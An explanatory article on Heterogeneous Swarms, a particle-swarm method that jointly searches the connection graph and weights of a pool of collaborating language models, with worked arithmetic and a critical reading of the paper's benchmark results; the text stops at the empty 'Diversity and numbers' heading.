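# Heterogeneous Swarms: Shangbin Feng's method for jointly optimizing model roles and weights in multi-LLM systems

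## What problem does Heterogeneous Swarms address, and what does it build on?

Heterogeneous Swarms is an algorithm for building systems in which several large language models work together on one answer. A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. The algorithm starts with a pool of LLMs and simultaneously searches for better weights and for an arrangement that determines which models receive which others' output.

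Its lead author, Shangbin Feng, is a PhD student at the University of Washington who works with Yulia Tsvetkov. Feng studies model collaboration, in which models that different people trained on different data "collaborate, compose and complement each other", according to a profile by the university's Allen School of computer science.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first described the method in *Heterogeneous Swarms*, a preprint dated 6 February 2025. The eleven authors come from the University of Washington and Google. The paper later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a large annual machine learning conference. The abstract changed only in the number of rival methods compared, from 15 in the preprint to 17 in the NeurIPS version. Both versions give an average margin of 18.5% across 12 tasks.

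### Fixed weights and fixed roles

A multi-LLM system is a set of language models that jointly produce one answer. In a simple system, the first model drafts a solution, the second looks for mistakes, and the third reads both texts and writes the final version. The models may be copies of one model with different instructions, or experts that are each fine-tuned (trained further) on one kind of data, such as code or medical questions. In both cases, the hope is that the group can correctly answer questions that its members would get wrong alone.

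Feng and colleagues see two limits in earlier multi-LLM systems, and many systems have both. Some have fixed weights, meaning that they use the same models for every task and role and vary only the input text. A model that is bad at checking arithmetic stays bad at it, whatever role the prompt assigns. Others have fixed roles, meaning that a person decides in advance which model drafts, which criticises and which gives the final answer, and writes the prompts to match. This requires some prior idea of how to divide the task, and a new task may need a different division.

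One of the fixed-role systems the paper cites is Feng's own. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024), Feng and five co-authors used several models to decide when one of them should decline to answer. The Allen School profile describes two versions. In the cooperative version, a model proposes an answer, and feedback from the other models is used to decide whether to answer or abstain. In the competitive version, the other models give a model conflicting information, and it has to decide whether to abstain. People designed both procedures, and neither includes a way to find out whether a different one would work better.

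The case for treating the two limits together is that they interact. A model that answers first, from the question alone, needs different skills from a model that reads four conflicting drafts and has to pick one. Weights that improve a model in one position may make it worse in another, so a search that settles the arrangement first and the weights afterwards can miss good combinations. However, changing a model's weights requires access to them, which rules out models that a company offers only through its own interface. It is also harder to see why an arrangement has the shape it has when it comes from a numerical search than when a person wrote it.

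### A system as a graph with a score

Arrangements must be in numerical form for a computer to search over them. Feng and colleagues represent a multi-LLM system as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of points connected by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each point is a model, and an arrow from model *i* to model *j* means that *j* receives *i*'s output as input.

Suppose model 1 is good at science, model 2 at writing code and model 3 at step-by-step reasoning. Model 1 passes its output to both of the others, and model 2 passes its output to model 3. An adjacency matrix records these connections in a table, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if model *i* passes its output to model *j*, and 0 otherwise.

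| | to model 1 | to model 2 | to model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from model 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| from model 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| from model 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row shows which models receive a given model's output, and each column shows which models' outputs a given model receives. Column 1 is empty, so model 1 receives only the question and can run first. Model 2 runs next, using the question and model 1's output. Model 3 then uses the question and both outputs to produce the system's answer. This is a topological order, meaning that every model runs after all the models whose outputs it receives. The graph must be acyclic because a loop can make such an order impossible. If model 3 also sent its output to model 1, no model could run first, since each would need another's output.

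In Heterogeneous Swarms, a model's role is its place in the graph, meaning which models' outputs it receives and which models receive its output. This is narrower than what "role" means in most writing about AI agents. For example, a model that receives the question along with two other models' answers, and has no model after it, ends up doing something like judging even though nobody instructs it to act as a judge.

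Three models allow 25 different DAGs, while ten models, the number used in the paper's experiments, allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Trying them all is impractical, but the matrix entries can also be numbers between 0 and 1 that express how likely each arrow is. A search can adjust these numbers by small amounts, which it cannot do when each arrow is either present or absent.

The search also uses a utility function to compare systems. The function takes a system and returns a single number, usually the system's accuracy on a small development set, which contains questions with known answers that the search may use freely. If the three models above answer 131 of 200 such questions correctly, the utility is 0.655. If they answer 140 correctly after the arrow from model 1 to model 2 is removed, the utility rises to 0.70, which is evidence that the system works better without that arrow. The search can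 score a change in model 2's weights in the same way.

Ordinary training of a neural network relies on gradients. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A count of correct answers provides no useful gradient, because a tiny change in one weight will usually leave all 200 answers unchanged. So the method needs a search that uses only the scores.

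### Particle swarm optimization

Particle swarm optimization (PSO), which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced in 1995, is a search of that kind. It maintains many candidate solutions, called particles, at once. Each particle has a location *x*, the candidate itself, and a velocity *v*, the direction and distance of its current movement. After every move, the utility function scores the new location. The algorithm then adjusts the particles' velocities based on the best and worst locations found so far.

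In the form that Feng and colleagues use, the update for one particle is

$$v \leftarrow \frac{1}{C}\Big[r_v\phi_v\,v + r_p\phi_p\,(p-x) + r_g\phi_g\,(g-x) - r_w\phi_w\,(g_w-x)\Big]$$

$$x \leftarrow x + \lambda v$$

The first term in the brackets is inertia, which keeps the particle moving in its current direction. The second pulls it towards *p*, its personal best, the highest-scoring location it has visited. The third pulls it towards *g*, the global best, the highest-scoring location any particle has visited. The fourth has a minus sign and pushes it away from *g_w*, the global worst. The user chooses the four coefficients φ, which set how much each term counts. The four factors *r* are random numbers between 0 and 1, redrawn each time so that two particles in similar positions do not make identical moves.

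*C* is the sum of the four products *rφ*. Dividing by it makes the new velocity a weighted average of the four influences, which keeps several large random numbers from making the velocity too large. The step length λ then sets how far the particle moves along that velocity.

One step in one dimension shows the arithmetic. A particle sits at *x* = 1 with velocity 0, and its personal best is also 1, because it has not been anywhere else. The global best is 3 and the global worst is 0. The coefficients for inertia, personal best, global best and global worst are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, all random factors happen to be 1, and λ is 0.5. The coefficients add up to 1, so *C* = 1 and

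$$v = 0.2\cdot 0 + 0.3\,(1-1) + 0.4\,(3-1) - 0.1\,(0-1) = 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$$

$$x = 1 + 0.5\cdot 0.9 = 1.45$$

The particle moves slightly less than a quarter of the way to the best known point. If the random factor on the global pull had been 0.5, the bracket would have been 0.5, *C* 0.8, the velocity 0.625 and the new location about 1.31.

If 1.45 scores better than 1 did, it becomes the new personal best. With all random factors at 1 again, the terms of the next velocity are 0.18 from inertia, 0.62 from the global best and 0.145 from the global worst, which add up to 0.945. The particle moves to about 1.92. The push away from the worst point grew from 0.1 to 0.145 because, by a quirk of the formula, the repulsion gets stronger with distance. Even a particle exactly on the global best is pushed past it, so the search also covers points on the far side.

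In principle, the same procedure works when *x* is a long list of numbers, such as the nine entries of a three-model adjacency matrix or all the weights of a language model.

### Model Swarms

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already put the second of those uses into practice in *Model Swarms*. They treated each language model as a particle and let a group of them move through weight space, where each point is one possible setting of a model's weights. They posted the paper in October 2024, four months before Heterogeneous Swarms, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. Heterogeneous Swarms has eleven authors, seven of whom had worked on *Model Swarms*.

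The search begins with a pool of experts that share one architecture, because their weights must correspond one to one to be meaningfully added and subtracted. By default these were versions of Google's Gemma-7B, each with its own adapter, a small set of extra weights produced by fine-tuning. The search adds random blends of the experts to the pool. Each particle gets a starting velocity towards another particle, and then the loop of scoring and moving begins. The utility function can score particles on as few as 200 examples. A particle restarts if it goes a long time without improving, and the steps get shorter as the search proceeds.

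Heterogeneous Swarms reports average gains of 21.0% on three reasoning datasets, 14.1% on three safety datasets and 4.9% on three knowledge datasets. Each gain is measured against whichever of 12 other ways of combining models did best on that dataset. The largest gain on a single dataset was 29.7%, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8k. When one search covered two tasks in the same field, such as two legal datasets, the average gain was 5.7%.

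These results are good, but they depend a fair amount on tuning and luck. The team chose the coefficients by trying many combinations. On NLGraph, a test of graph problems written in plain language, the search scored 0.672 at its best settings and 0.585 on average over the settings tried. In repeated runs, the best model found beat the strongest rival 73% of the time. The starting velocity also seemed to matter, since the NLGraph score was 0.523 when velocities began at zero, as they do in Heterogeneous Swarms.

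To test whether the search created new abilities or just spread existing ones around, the team counted the questions that every expert got wrong at the start. After the search, an average of 44.8% of these across four datasets were answered correctly by at least one expert. Some of that must be chance where the questions are multiple choice, because a pool of ten or more altered models has many tries at a question with four options, and one correct answer is enough to count. Still, only 10.4% of the experts that finished first had started there, and 56.9% had started in the bottom half.

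The formula limits what such a search can find. Every term in it is a difference between locations that particles have already visited, so particles can only move along directions that separate the starting experts. Ten experts span at most nine such directions, however many weights each model has. In the paper's test of diversity, a pool of ten different experts beat a pool of ten copies of one expert by 35.3%. But identical copies have no differences between them, so every term is zero and the swarm cannot move. The test therefore compares a search with no search. The better evidence for diversity is the general upward trend through the pools in between, which had five copies each of two experts and two copies each of five experts.

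Every particle in Model Swarms pursues the same goal. During the search, the experts influence one another only through the best and worst locations found, and none of them reads another's output. Afterward, each is a self-contained model that answers questions by itself. Feng and coauthors contrasted these uniform experts with multi-agent systems, where models have different roles but people mostly write those roles by hand. They named the automatic discovery of heterogeneous, collaborating models as future work.

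Heterogeneous Swarms follows that suggestion by running PSO on the adjacency matrix as well as on the weights. In Model Swarms, each model answers alone and gets its own score, which PSO uses to guide the search. When ten models produce one answer together, the utility function scores only the group, so optimizing one model's weights requires a way to estimate how much that model contributed.

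## How does the algorithm find roles and weights?

Heterogeneous Swarms alternates between two searches. The role-step searches for a better graph while the models' weights stay fixed. The weight-step then keeps the best graph and searches for better weights. Each iteration consists of both steps, and the next role-step uses the updated models.

A run starts with *n* models and *N* adjacency matrices full of random numbers. Both *n* and *N* are 10 in the paper's experiments, so the swarm in the role-step has ten particles, each a table of 100 numbers.

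### Role-step: scoring and moving the matrices

The program uses a procedure called G-decode to turn each matrix into a graph. It then runs the models in topological order on every question in the development set and scores the matrix by the share of correct answers.

Each model gets the question, any outputs passed to it, and one of three short instructions. The first model's instruction is to answer the question. Models in the middle are told to answer with the help of the earlier responses, and that they may ignore any that are wrong or unhelpful. The last model gets the same instruction as the middle ones, plus a request for a final, definite answer.

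None of these prompts assigns a job such as planner or critic. In slides for a course at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, Abhinav Biju and Eric Fackelman explain the method using a graph of six models with labels like "Task Interpreter" and "Synthesizer". They warn that the labels are only an illustration and that roles in the real system are implicit. Still, a prompt that lets a model ignore bad responses gives it some encouragement to judge them. The search determines which models do this and whose responses they see.

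Once all ten matrices have scores, PSO adjusts them. If the entry for the arrow from model 1 to model 2 is 0.3 in one matrix and 0.9 in the best matrix so far, the pull towards the global best raises the 0.3. The same pull moves the other entries towards their values in the best matrix, and the new matrices go through G-decode in the next iteration. This process requires only that the models can read and write text.

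### G-decode: from numbers to arrows

G-decode builds the graph backwards, starting with the model that will give the final answer. Take three models and this matrix:

| | to model 1 | to model 2 | to model 3 | Out-degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from model 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| from model 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| from model 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

A model's out-degree is the sum of its row, and it measures how strongly the model tends to send its output to others. The end model sends its output to no other model, so G-decode is more likely to choose a model with a low out-degree for that position. It picks one at random, with probability proportional to the inverse of its out-degree. The inverses here are 0.77, 1.11 and 2.5, so model 1 has an 18% chance, model 2 has 25% and model 3 has 57%.

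The draw uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely options, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least a threshold *p*. If *p* were 0.8, model 1 would drop out because models 3 and 2 already total 82%, and model 3's chance would rise to 69%.

Suppose the draw picks model 3. The other models now join one at a time, and this time a high out-degree makes a model more likely to come next. Each new model *u* can send arrows only to the set *E* of models already in the graph. The probability of an arrow from *u* to a model *v* in that set is

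$$P(u\to v)=\frac{e^{a_{uv}}}{\sum_{i\in E}e^{a_{ui}}}$$

where *a_uv* is the matrix entry in row *u* and column *v*. This formula, known as a softmax, turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

If model 2 joins next, model 3 is the only possible receiver, so the arrow from 2 to 3 is certain. Model 1 joins last and has two possible receivers. Since *e*^0.9 is about 2.46 and *e*^0.4 is about 1.49, the arrow to model 2 has probability 2.46/(2.46 + 1.49), or about 0.62, and the arrow to model 3 has probability 0.38.

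Every arrow points from a model that joined later to one that joined earlier, so the arrows can't form a cycle. The models can therefore always run in the reverse of the order they joined, with the end model last.

An arrow's probability depends on both its matrix entry and which other receivers are available. In the example, an entry of 0.7 gave an arrow with probability 1, while an entry of 0.9 gave one with probability 0.62. Preferences become weaker when there are many receivers. If all entries lie between 0 and 1, the last model to join a ten-model graph has at most a 25% chance of an arrow to any particular one of the other nine. Sharper preferences require entries outside that range, which the PSO formula allows.

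The order of joining also affects how many models each one can send to. A model with a high out-degree is likely to join early, when there are few possible receivers, while one with a low out-degree that misses the end position is likely to join late, when there are many. This makes it hard to tell from the matrix's entries how they will affect the graph.

The pseudocode seems to make a separate random draw for each arrow. In that case, model 1 has a 0.38 × 0.62 = 23.5% chance of getting no outgoing arrow, and its answer would then go unused. In a ten-model graph whose matrix entries are all about equal, an average of between two and three models would have no outgoing arrow, but the search would still run them. A single draw for each model would avoid the problem, but then no model could send its output to two others. Either way, each model after the first sends one arrow on average, so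 a ten-model graph would have about nine of the 45 possible arrows.

Because G-decode is random, one matrix can produce many graphs. This matrix would produce the graph from the previous section, with arrows from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3, only about 5% of the time with separate draws and no top-p cut-off. A high score may therefore come from a good graph drawn by chance, but PSO assigns the score to the matrix and moves the other matrices towards it. The program also saves the best graph, so decoding the matrix again does not lose it.

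The randomness is probably greatest at the start. In Biju and Fackelman's four-model example, the out-degrees are 1.03, 0.98, 0.88 and 0.94, so each model has a 23% to 27% chance of taking the end position, close to the 25% of an even draw. This helps the search try many arrangements, but it also makes early differences in score weak evidence of the matrices' quality.

### Weight-step: estimating one model's contribution

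It is hard to tell how much each model contributes to a system's score, because the score also depends on what the other models do with its answer. They may ignore a good model's answer or correct a weak model's mistakes. Removing a model and scoring the system again does not isolate its contribution, since this also removes its connections and changes what the other models receive.

Feng and colleagues use an estimate they call the JFK-score. The program takes the best graph from the role-step and fills its positions with randomly chosen models, *M* times over. One model may fill several positions in the same assignment, and another may fill none. Each assignment produces a complete system, which the program scores on the development set. The JFK-score of model *i* is then

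$$\text{JFK}(x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}c_{ij}\,f_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}c_{ij}}$$

where *x_i* stands for the model's weights, *f_j* is the score of assignment *j*, and *c_ij* is the number of positions that model *i* fills in it. This is an average of the systems' scores in which a system counts twice if the model appears in it twice.

For example, take three models, A, B and C, and a graph with three positions:

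| Assignment | Score | Copies of A | Copies of B | Copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, B, C | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, C | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Model A's JFK-score is (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5)/3 = 0.567. Model B's is (1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3)/3 = 0.400, and model C's is (1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5)/3 = 0.433. A has the highest score because systems with more copies of it did better.

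The estimate takes far less computation than trying all 10 billion ways to fill ten positions from a pool of ten models, since the paper's experiments try only ten per iteration. But the estimate is also rough. Suppose a system's score were the average of its members' abilities. Each position would then account for a tenth of the score, and a model whose ability was 0.2 higher than another's would on average have a JFK-score only 0.02 higher. With ten assignments, chance differences in the models' companions can produce a gap of about that size. Real systems don't simply average abilities, and the last model probably matters more than most. A model's score would then also depend on how often it was randomly given the last position.

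A deeper problem is that the JFK-score averages over positions. The argument for searching roles and weights together was that a model needs different skills in different positions. But a model that is excellent in the last position and poor everywhere else will get a mediocre JFK-score, even if the best graph puts it last. The weight-step therefore favours models that are useful throughout the graph. It fits them to the other models and to the graph as a whole, since every assignment uses the same arrows, but it does not directly train each model for its own role.

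### Weight-step: moving the weights

The program then runs PSO on the models, as in Model Swarms, with the JFK-score in place of each model's accuracy when it works alone. In the example, A is the global best and B the global worst. Take the coefficients from the previous section's PSO example (0.2 for inertia, 0.3 for the personal best, 0.4 for the global best and 0.1 for the global worst), with all random factors at 1 and a step length of 0.5. In the first iteration all velocities are zero and every model is at its own personal best, so only the two global terms count. For model C,

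$$v_C = 0.4\,(A-C)-0.1\,(B-C)$$

$$C_{\text{new}} = C+0.5\,v_C = 0.85\,C+0.20\,A-0.05\,B$$

Each letter stands for a model's long list of weights, and the program does this sum for each weight in the list. The new C is mostly the old C, with some of A added and a little of B subtracted. By the same arithmetic, B becomes 0.80 B + 0.20 A. Even A, the best model, changes to 1.05 A − 0.05 B, because it moves away from B, the worst.

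In this step, the difference between any two of the three models shrinks by exactly 15%. The pull towards a single best model makes the models more alike, even though the method relies on their differences. Later steps are less uniform because the models have separate personal bests and velocities, and the random factors vary. But the formula doesn't reward a model for being different from the others, so any lasting specialization has to come from the starting experts, their separate paths through the search, or their places in the graph.

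The role search and the weight search also affect each other's scores. A matrix may have reached its personal best with models whose weights have since changed, and a model may have received its highest JFK-score in an earlier graph, alongside different models. PSO compares old and new scores directly, even though they were measured under different conditions. The search can still work, because a good graph will often stay good after small changes to the models, but this mismatch is a reason to test the final system on questions the search did not use.

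The algorithm stops when the best utility has not improved for a set number of iterations, or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations (20 in the experiments). It produces one graph and one set of adapted models, which are then used to answer all new questions of that kind.

### Which models can take part

Like Model Swarms, the weight-step needs models that share an architecture and, in practice, usually a starting point. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) gives the standard example for methods that merge or search weights, a set of adapters fine-tuned from a common base model. Models that exchange only text can have different architectures and starting points.

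The role-step can therefore run alone on a mixed pool, or on models that companies offer only through an API. Without the weight-step, the search can move a weak model to another place in the graph but cannot improve it.

*MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library of 26 model collaboration methods, uses this reduced version. It describes Heterogeneous Swarms as a graph search by PSO on the development set, with no change to the models' weights. The method could therefore run on a pool of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, which have different architectures, while Model Swarms and the library's other weight-based methods could not. The page for the released *MoCo* package lists Heterogeneous Swarms among the methods that exchange text, and warns that the library adapts the core ideas of papers without trying to reproduce them. Results from *MoCo* are therefore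 evidence about the role-step, but provide little evidence about the joint search.

Distillation can also convert a mixed pool of models to a single architecture before the search. It trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs. For an experiment with up to 16 models of different kinds, Feng and colleagues distilled each model into a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B before they ran weight-based methods. The students' weights then correspond, so the weight-step could in principle use them. This requires ordinary gradient training before the search begins, and a student may not learn everything that made its teacher worth including.

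### What a run costs

Most of the computing goes into scoring. Scoring one graph or one assignment takes *n* model calls per development question. Each iteration scores *N* graphs in the role-step and *M* assignments in the weight-step, so it takes *n*(*N* + *M*) calls per question. With *n*, *N* and *M* all at 10, that is 200 calls per question, or 40,000 for a development set of 200 questions. Twenty iterations would take 800,000 calls. A run that stops early takes fewer, but repeating the search with different settings, as the experiments did, adds to the total.

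Feng and colleagues' MoCo paper estimates computation at two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) that a model processes, and six for each token it trains on. By that estimate, if a call averages 1,000 tokens, 800,000 calls take about as much arithmetic as fine-tuning one of the models on 270 million tokens. A university group with a few good processors could manage this, but it is a lot of computation for learning from 200 questions. The calls do not need the extra memory that gradients take up, and the ten graphs in a role-step can run at the same time on separate machines.

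The number of calls needed for scoring also limits how precise the search can be. Larger development sets would make scores less noisy, and more random assignments would make the JFK-scores more reliable, but each adds calls in direct proportion. Doubling *M* to 20, for example, would raise the number of calls per iteration from 40,000 to 60,000.

After the search, the system makes ten model calls to answer each new question, while a single model makes one. Models with no path between them can run at the same time, so the delay depends on the longest path. In the worst case, all ten models run one after another, and the later ones read longer inputs that include earlier answers. Model Swarms avoids these extra calls because its search produces one model that answers alone. The joint search is therefore worthwhile only if the resulting system is better by enough to justify the extra calls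 on every question.

### Possible extensions

G-decode always produces a graph without cycles, so a model cannot revise its answer after another model criticizes it. A system with loops would allow this, but it would need another way to decide which model runs first and when to stop.

The search also settles on one graph for a whole task, so an easy sum and a hard one both go through the same ten models. Sending the easy sum to one model would save calls, but the role-step cannot choose a graph for each new question, because it finds graphs by testing candidates on questions with known answers. The program would instead need to predict a suitable graph from the question itself.

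In principle, the graph could also include tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. The role-step could place a tool much as it places a model, if the tool can use the text it receives. The weight-step would have to skip tools, because they have no language model weights to blend.

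## How well does it work, and how strong is the evidence?

Heterogeneous Swarms beat every method it was compared with on 11 of the 12 datasets in the preprint. But most of the margins are small, and much of the 18.5% average improvement comes from two very small test sets.

The main experiments start from the same pool as Model Swarms, ten experts based on Gemma-7B. Each expert was fine-tuned on one of ten domains in Tulu-v2, a public collection of example instructions and answers. The experts therefore differ in training data but not in architecture.

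Feng and colleagues compared the method with 15 other methods in five families. The simplest use the best single expert or combine all ten experts' predictions. A second family merges the experts' weights by a fixed rule, and a third, which includes Model Swarms, adapts the merging to the task. A fourth connects the models in a fixed arrangement, such as a chain or a star. The fifth adapts the arrangement to the task. GPTSwarm, for example, learns which connections between agents to keep.

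The scores here are from the preprint. Feng and colleagues added two competing methods for the NeurIPS version, but the average margin did not change, so the additions seem to have made little difference.

| Dataset | What it tests | Heterogeneous Swarms | Best rival | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-pro | exam questions | 0.312 | 0.254 | 22.8% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | filling gaps in linked facts | 0.450 | 0.428 | 5.1% |
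| COM2 | common sense | 0.579 | 0.539 | 7.4% |
| GSM8k | grade-school mathematics | 0.481 | 0.459 | 4.8% |
| NLGraph | graph problems in plain language | 0.660 | 0.672 | −1.8% |
| Normad | social norms in different cultures | 0.588 | 0.554 | 6.1% |
| GAIA-text | tasks for an AI assistant | 0.250 | 0.143 | 74.8% |
| AB-kg | questions about a knowledge graph | 0.425 | 0.392 | 8.4% |
| AB-ltp | lateral thinking puzzles | 0.215 | 0.148 | 45.3% |
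| Qasper | questions about long documents | 0.266 | 0.225 | 18.2% |
| AbstainQA | knowing when not to answer | 0.220 | 0.175 | 25.7% |
| WoW | judging other models' answers | 0.590 | 0.565 | 4.4% |

Model Swarms scored highest on NLGraph and second-highest on several other datasets. Gemini, a Google model, rated some free-text answers from 1 to 10 for similarity to a reference answer, so not every score is a share of correct answers.

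### Where the 18.5% comes from

The headline figure is the mean of the last column, which compares the method with the best rival on each dataset. No single rival came second on every dataset, so the average margin over any one rival would be larger.

But the mean gain is not typical. The median gain is about 8%, and seven of the 12 gains are below 9%. The average absolute improvement is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When scores are low, as they are on GAIA-text, even a small absolute improvement is a large relative gain.

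GAIA-text has only 28 test questions. Heterogeneous Swarms answered seven correctly and the best rivals answered four, so each additional correct answer adds 25 percentage points to the relative gain on that dataset and about two points to the average over all 12 datasets. With one fewer correct answer, the headline average gain would have been about 16.4%. Excluding GAIA-text lowers the average to about 13%, and also excluding the lateral thinking test, which has 50 items, lowers it to about 10%.

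A lead of seven to four is also weak evidence that one system is better. If two equally good systems each answered 28 questions and got 11 right between them, the chance that a particular one of them got at least seven of the 11 would be about 25%.

### Significance

The preprint marks the improvement as statistically significant on five of the 12 datasets. It does not specify which comparison each mark refers to, and at least one mark is hard to explain if the comparison is with the runner-up.

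On Knowledge Crosswords, which has a three-star mark, Heterogeneous Swarms scored 0.450 and Model Swarms scored 0.428, a difference of 22 questions out of about 1,000. A standard two-proportion test gives a *z* value of about 1.0, which means two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

Both systems answered the same questions, so a paired test, which uses only the questions that exactly one system got right, might detect a difference that the standard test misses. But a net lead of 22 questions would be significant at the one-sided 1% level only if there were no more than about 90 such questions. There would probably be more, because both systems are right less than half the time and produce their answers in such different ways. So the stars may refer to a weaker rival or to some average of the rivals.

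The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single margin. If the method and the best rival were equally likely to win on each dataset, the method would win at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. Luck on the test questions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the way the experiments tuned the systems could still have given the method a systematic advantage.

### How many tries each method had

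Feng and colleagues ran their search up to 50 to 200 times with different settings and reported the best run, while some rival methods got 20 tries. The method with more tries will usually have the better best run, even if both are equally good on average. If run quality is normally distributed, the best of 20 runs is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.2 for the best of 50 and 2.7 for the best of 200.

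Results can vary widely between runs. On NLGraph, Model Swarms scored 0.087 higher with its best settings than it did on average across all settings. That gap is larger than Heterogeneous Swarms' lead on every dataset except GAIA-text. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of tries, or the same amount of computing, and would report the average run as well as the best.

This concern applies less to Model Swarms than to some of the other methods compared. Its NLGraph score in the comparison, 0.672, is the same one Feng and colleagues had reported after tuning it extensively themselves. The results against Model Swarms are therefore among the more trustworthy, and they include Heterogeneous Swarms' only loss and some of its smaller gains.

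Repeated tuning also increases the risk of overfitting to the development set. A run of 20 iterations scores up to 400 systems, so 50 to 200 full runs would score 20,000 to 80,000. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 0.5 has a random error of about 0.035, so many of the top scorers will have been lucky. Separate test questions prevent this luck from inflating the reported scores directly. But the search may still choose a system that suits its 200 questions better than it suits the task, a risk that Biju and Fackelman also raise.

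### Do both searches help?

In Feng and colleagues' tests, removing either half of the algorithm, the role-step or the weight-step, lowered scores on all 12 datasets.

Whether roles or weights mattered more depended on the task. Among the competing methods, those that change weights did 4.3% better than those that change roles on knowledge tasks, while those that change roles did 9.2% better on agent tasks. The ablations showed the same pattern on ten of the 12 datasets. This makes some sense, since a missing fact has to come from some model's weights, while a task with several stages may benefit more from a good division of work. But two of the three agent datasets have only 28 and 50 test items, so the 9.2% figure is uncertain.

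The version with only the weight-step often scored below Model Swarms, even though both search over weights with PSO. One plausible reason is that Model Swarms scores each model directly, while the weight-step relies only on the noisy JFK-score. Another is that the weight-step starts with zero velocities, a setting that hurt Model Swarms on NLGraph. The ablation therefore measures the value of adding the role-step to a fairly weak weight search. The comparison with Model Swarms better shows what the graph adds to the best weight search available, and the gains there are often smaller.

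The ablations also don't show that the two searches need to alternate. Removing a step shows that it contributes something, but optimizing the weights first and then searching for a graph might work just as well. Feng and colleagues show that the scores of both steps rise together over the iterations on Knowledge Crosswords, NLGraph and AB-kg, but one would expect this whether better graphs and better models help each other or the two searches improve independently.

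### Does the group do more than its members?

Feng and colleagues measure the benefit of working together with collaborative gain, or C-Gain. They sort the questions into groups *B*₀ to *B*₁₀, according to how many of the ten models answer them correctly alone. If four models can answer a question, the expected accuracy on it is 4/10. C-Gain is the amount by which the system exceeds this expectation, averaged over all the questions in the dataset *D*:

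$$\text{C-Gain}=\sum_{n=0}^{10}\frac{|B_n|}{|D|}\left(\text{Acc}(B_n)-\frac{n}{10}\right)$$

Here |*B_n*| is the number of questions in a group and Acc(*B_n*) is the system's accuracy on them. C-Gain was positive on all four datasets tested and averaged 0.213.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Adding up the first term over all the groups gives the system's overall accuracy. Adding up the second gives the average accuracy of the ten members. C-Gain is therefore just

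$$\text{C-Gain}=\text{accuracy of the system}-\text{average accuracy of its members}$$

A system can have a high C-Gain without any collaboration. Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions correctly and the other nine answer 30% each. Their average accuracy is 33%. A system that always passes on the best model's answer scores 60%, so its C-Gain is 0.27. This is higher than the average C-Gain in the paper, although the other nine models contributed nothing. Subtracting the best model's accuracy instead of the average accuracy would be a stricter measure.

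The results for *B*₀, the questions that no member answered correctly alone, look more like evidence of collaboration. The systems answered 18.1% of these correctly on average, which they could not have done by repeating an answer that a member gave alone.

Guessing might explain part of the 18.1%. A random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right 25% of the time, even if ten models have already got the question wrong. With ten options, the most that MMLU-pro offers, it is right 10% of the time. So 18.1% would be unremarkable on four-option questions but impressive on questions that require a number or a name. Because the figure is an average over four datasets, it doesn't show results for each type of question separately.

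Language models can also answer the same question differently on a second run. If ten models each had an independent 10% chance of answering a question correctly, all ten would fail about 35% of the time. Each model would still have a 10% chance of success on a new attempt at one of those questions. Running the ten members a second time on *B*₀ would show how much of the 18.1% comes from new attempts alone.

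### What the models do in their positions

The default prompts don't give any model a specialised job, so Feng and colleagues checked whether the models specialised anyway. They had Gemini-1.5-Flash classify the models' intermediate outputs as solving part of the problem, refining the previous answer, giving feedback, or being irrelevant.

The roles that models played varied by task. According to Biju and Fackelman, 44.4% of outputs on NLGraph solved part of the problem, while 40% of outputs on Knowledge Crosswords gave feedback. Models early in the graph mostly solved parts of the problem, and later ones more often refined or criticised. The share of irrelevant outputs fell as the search went on.

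This last trend is the most useful evidence because it suggests that the search found systems in which more of the models did something relevant. The difference between early and late positions is partly unavoidable, since the first model has no earlier answer to refine or criticise. The labels are also uncertain because Gemini's prompt contained the problem and the output to be labelled, but not the earlier responses given to the model that wrote that output. Gemini therefore had to identify refinements from their wording.

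Two worked examples in the preprint's appendix show what such exchanges can look like. In one, the models must find the shortest path between nodes 3 and 0 in a network with numbered distances. The first model proposes a route of length 6 that uses a connection between nodes 6 and 3. A second model points out that this connection does not exist, and a third finds a route of length 5 through node 7. Another model then combines two earlier responses into a route of length 8 that visits node 5 twice. The last model compares this with the route through node 7 and correctly chooses the shorter one.

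The other example asks for a Turing Award winner who studied at Princeton and at a second university. One model lists John Nash, who never won the Turing Award, along with Andrew Yao and Dana Scott. Another lists Marvin Minsky but also includes "Turing Award" and "Princeton University" as possible people. Later models discard those two entries, combine the remaining names and arrive at the right answer, Minsky and Harvard. Rejecting the whole second list would have lost that answer.

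Both examples show models correcting one another, but they used a non-default prompt with the instruction to "solve part of the following problem and delegate the rest to future steps". The examples therefore show that these models can share a task when asked, but not that the graph search makes them do so.

### Diversity and numbers

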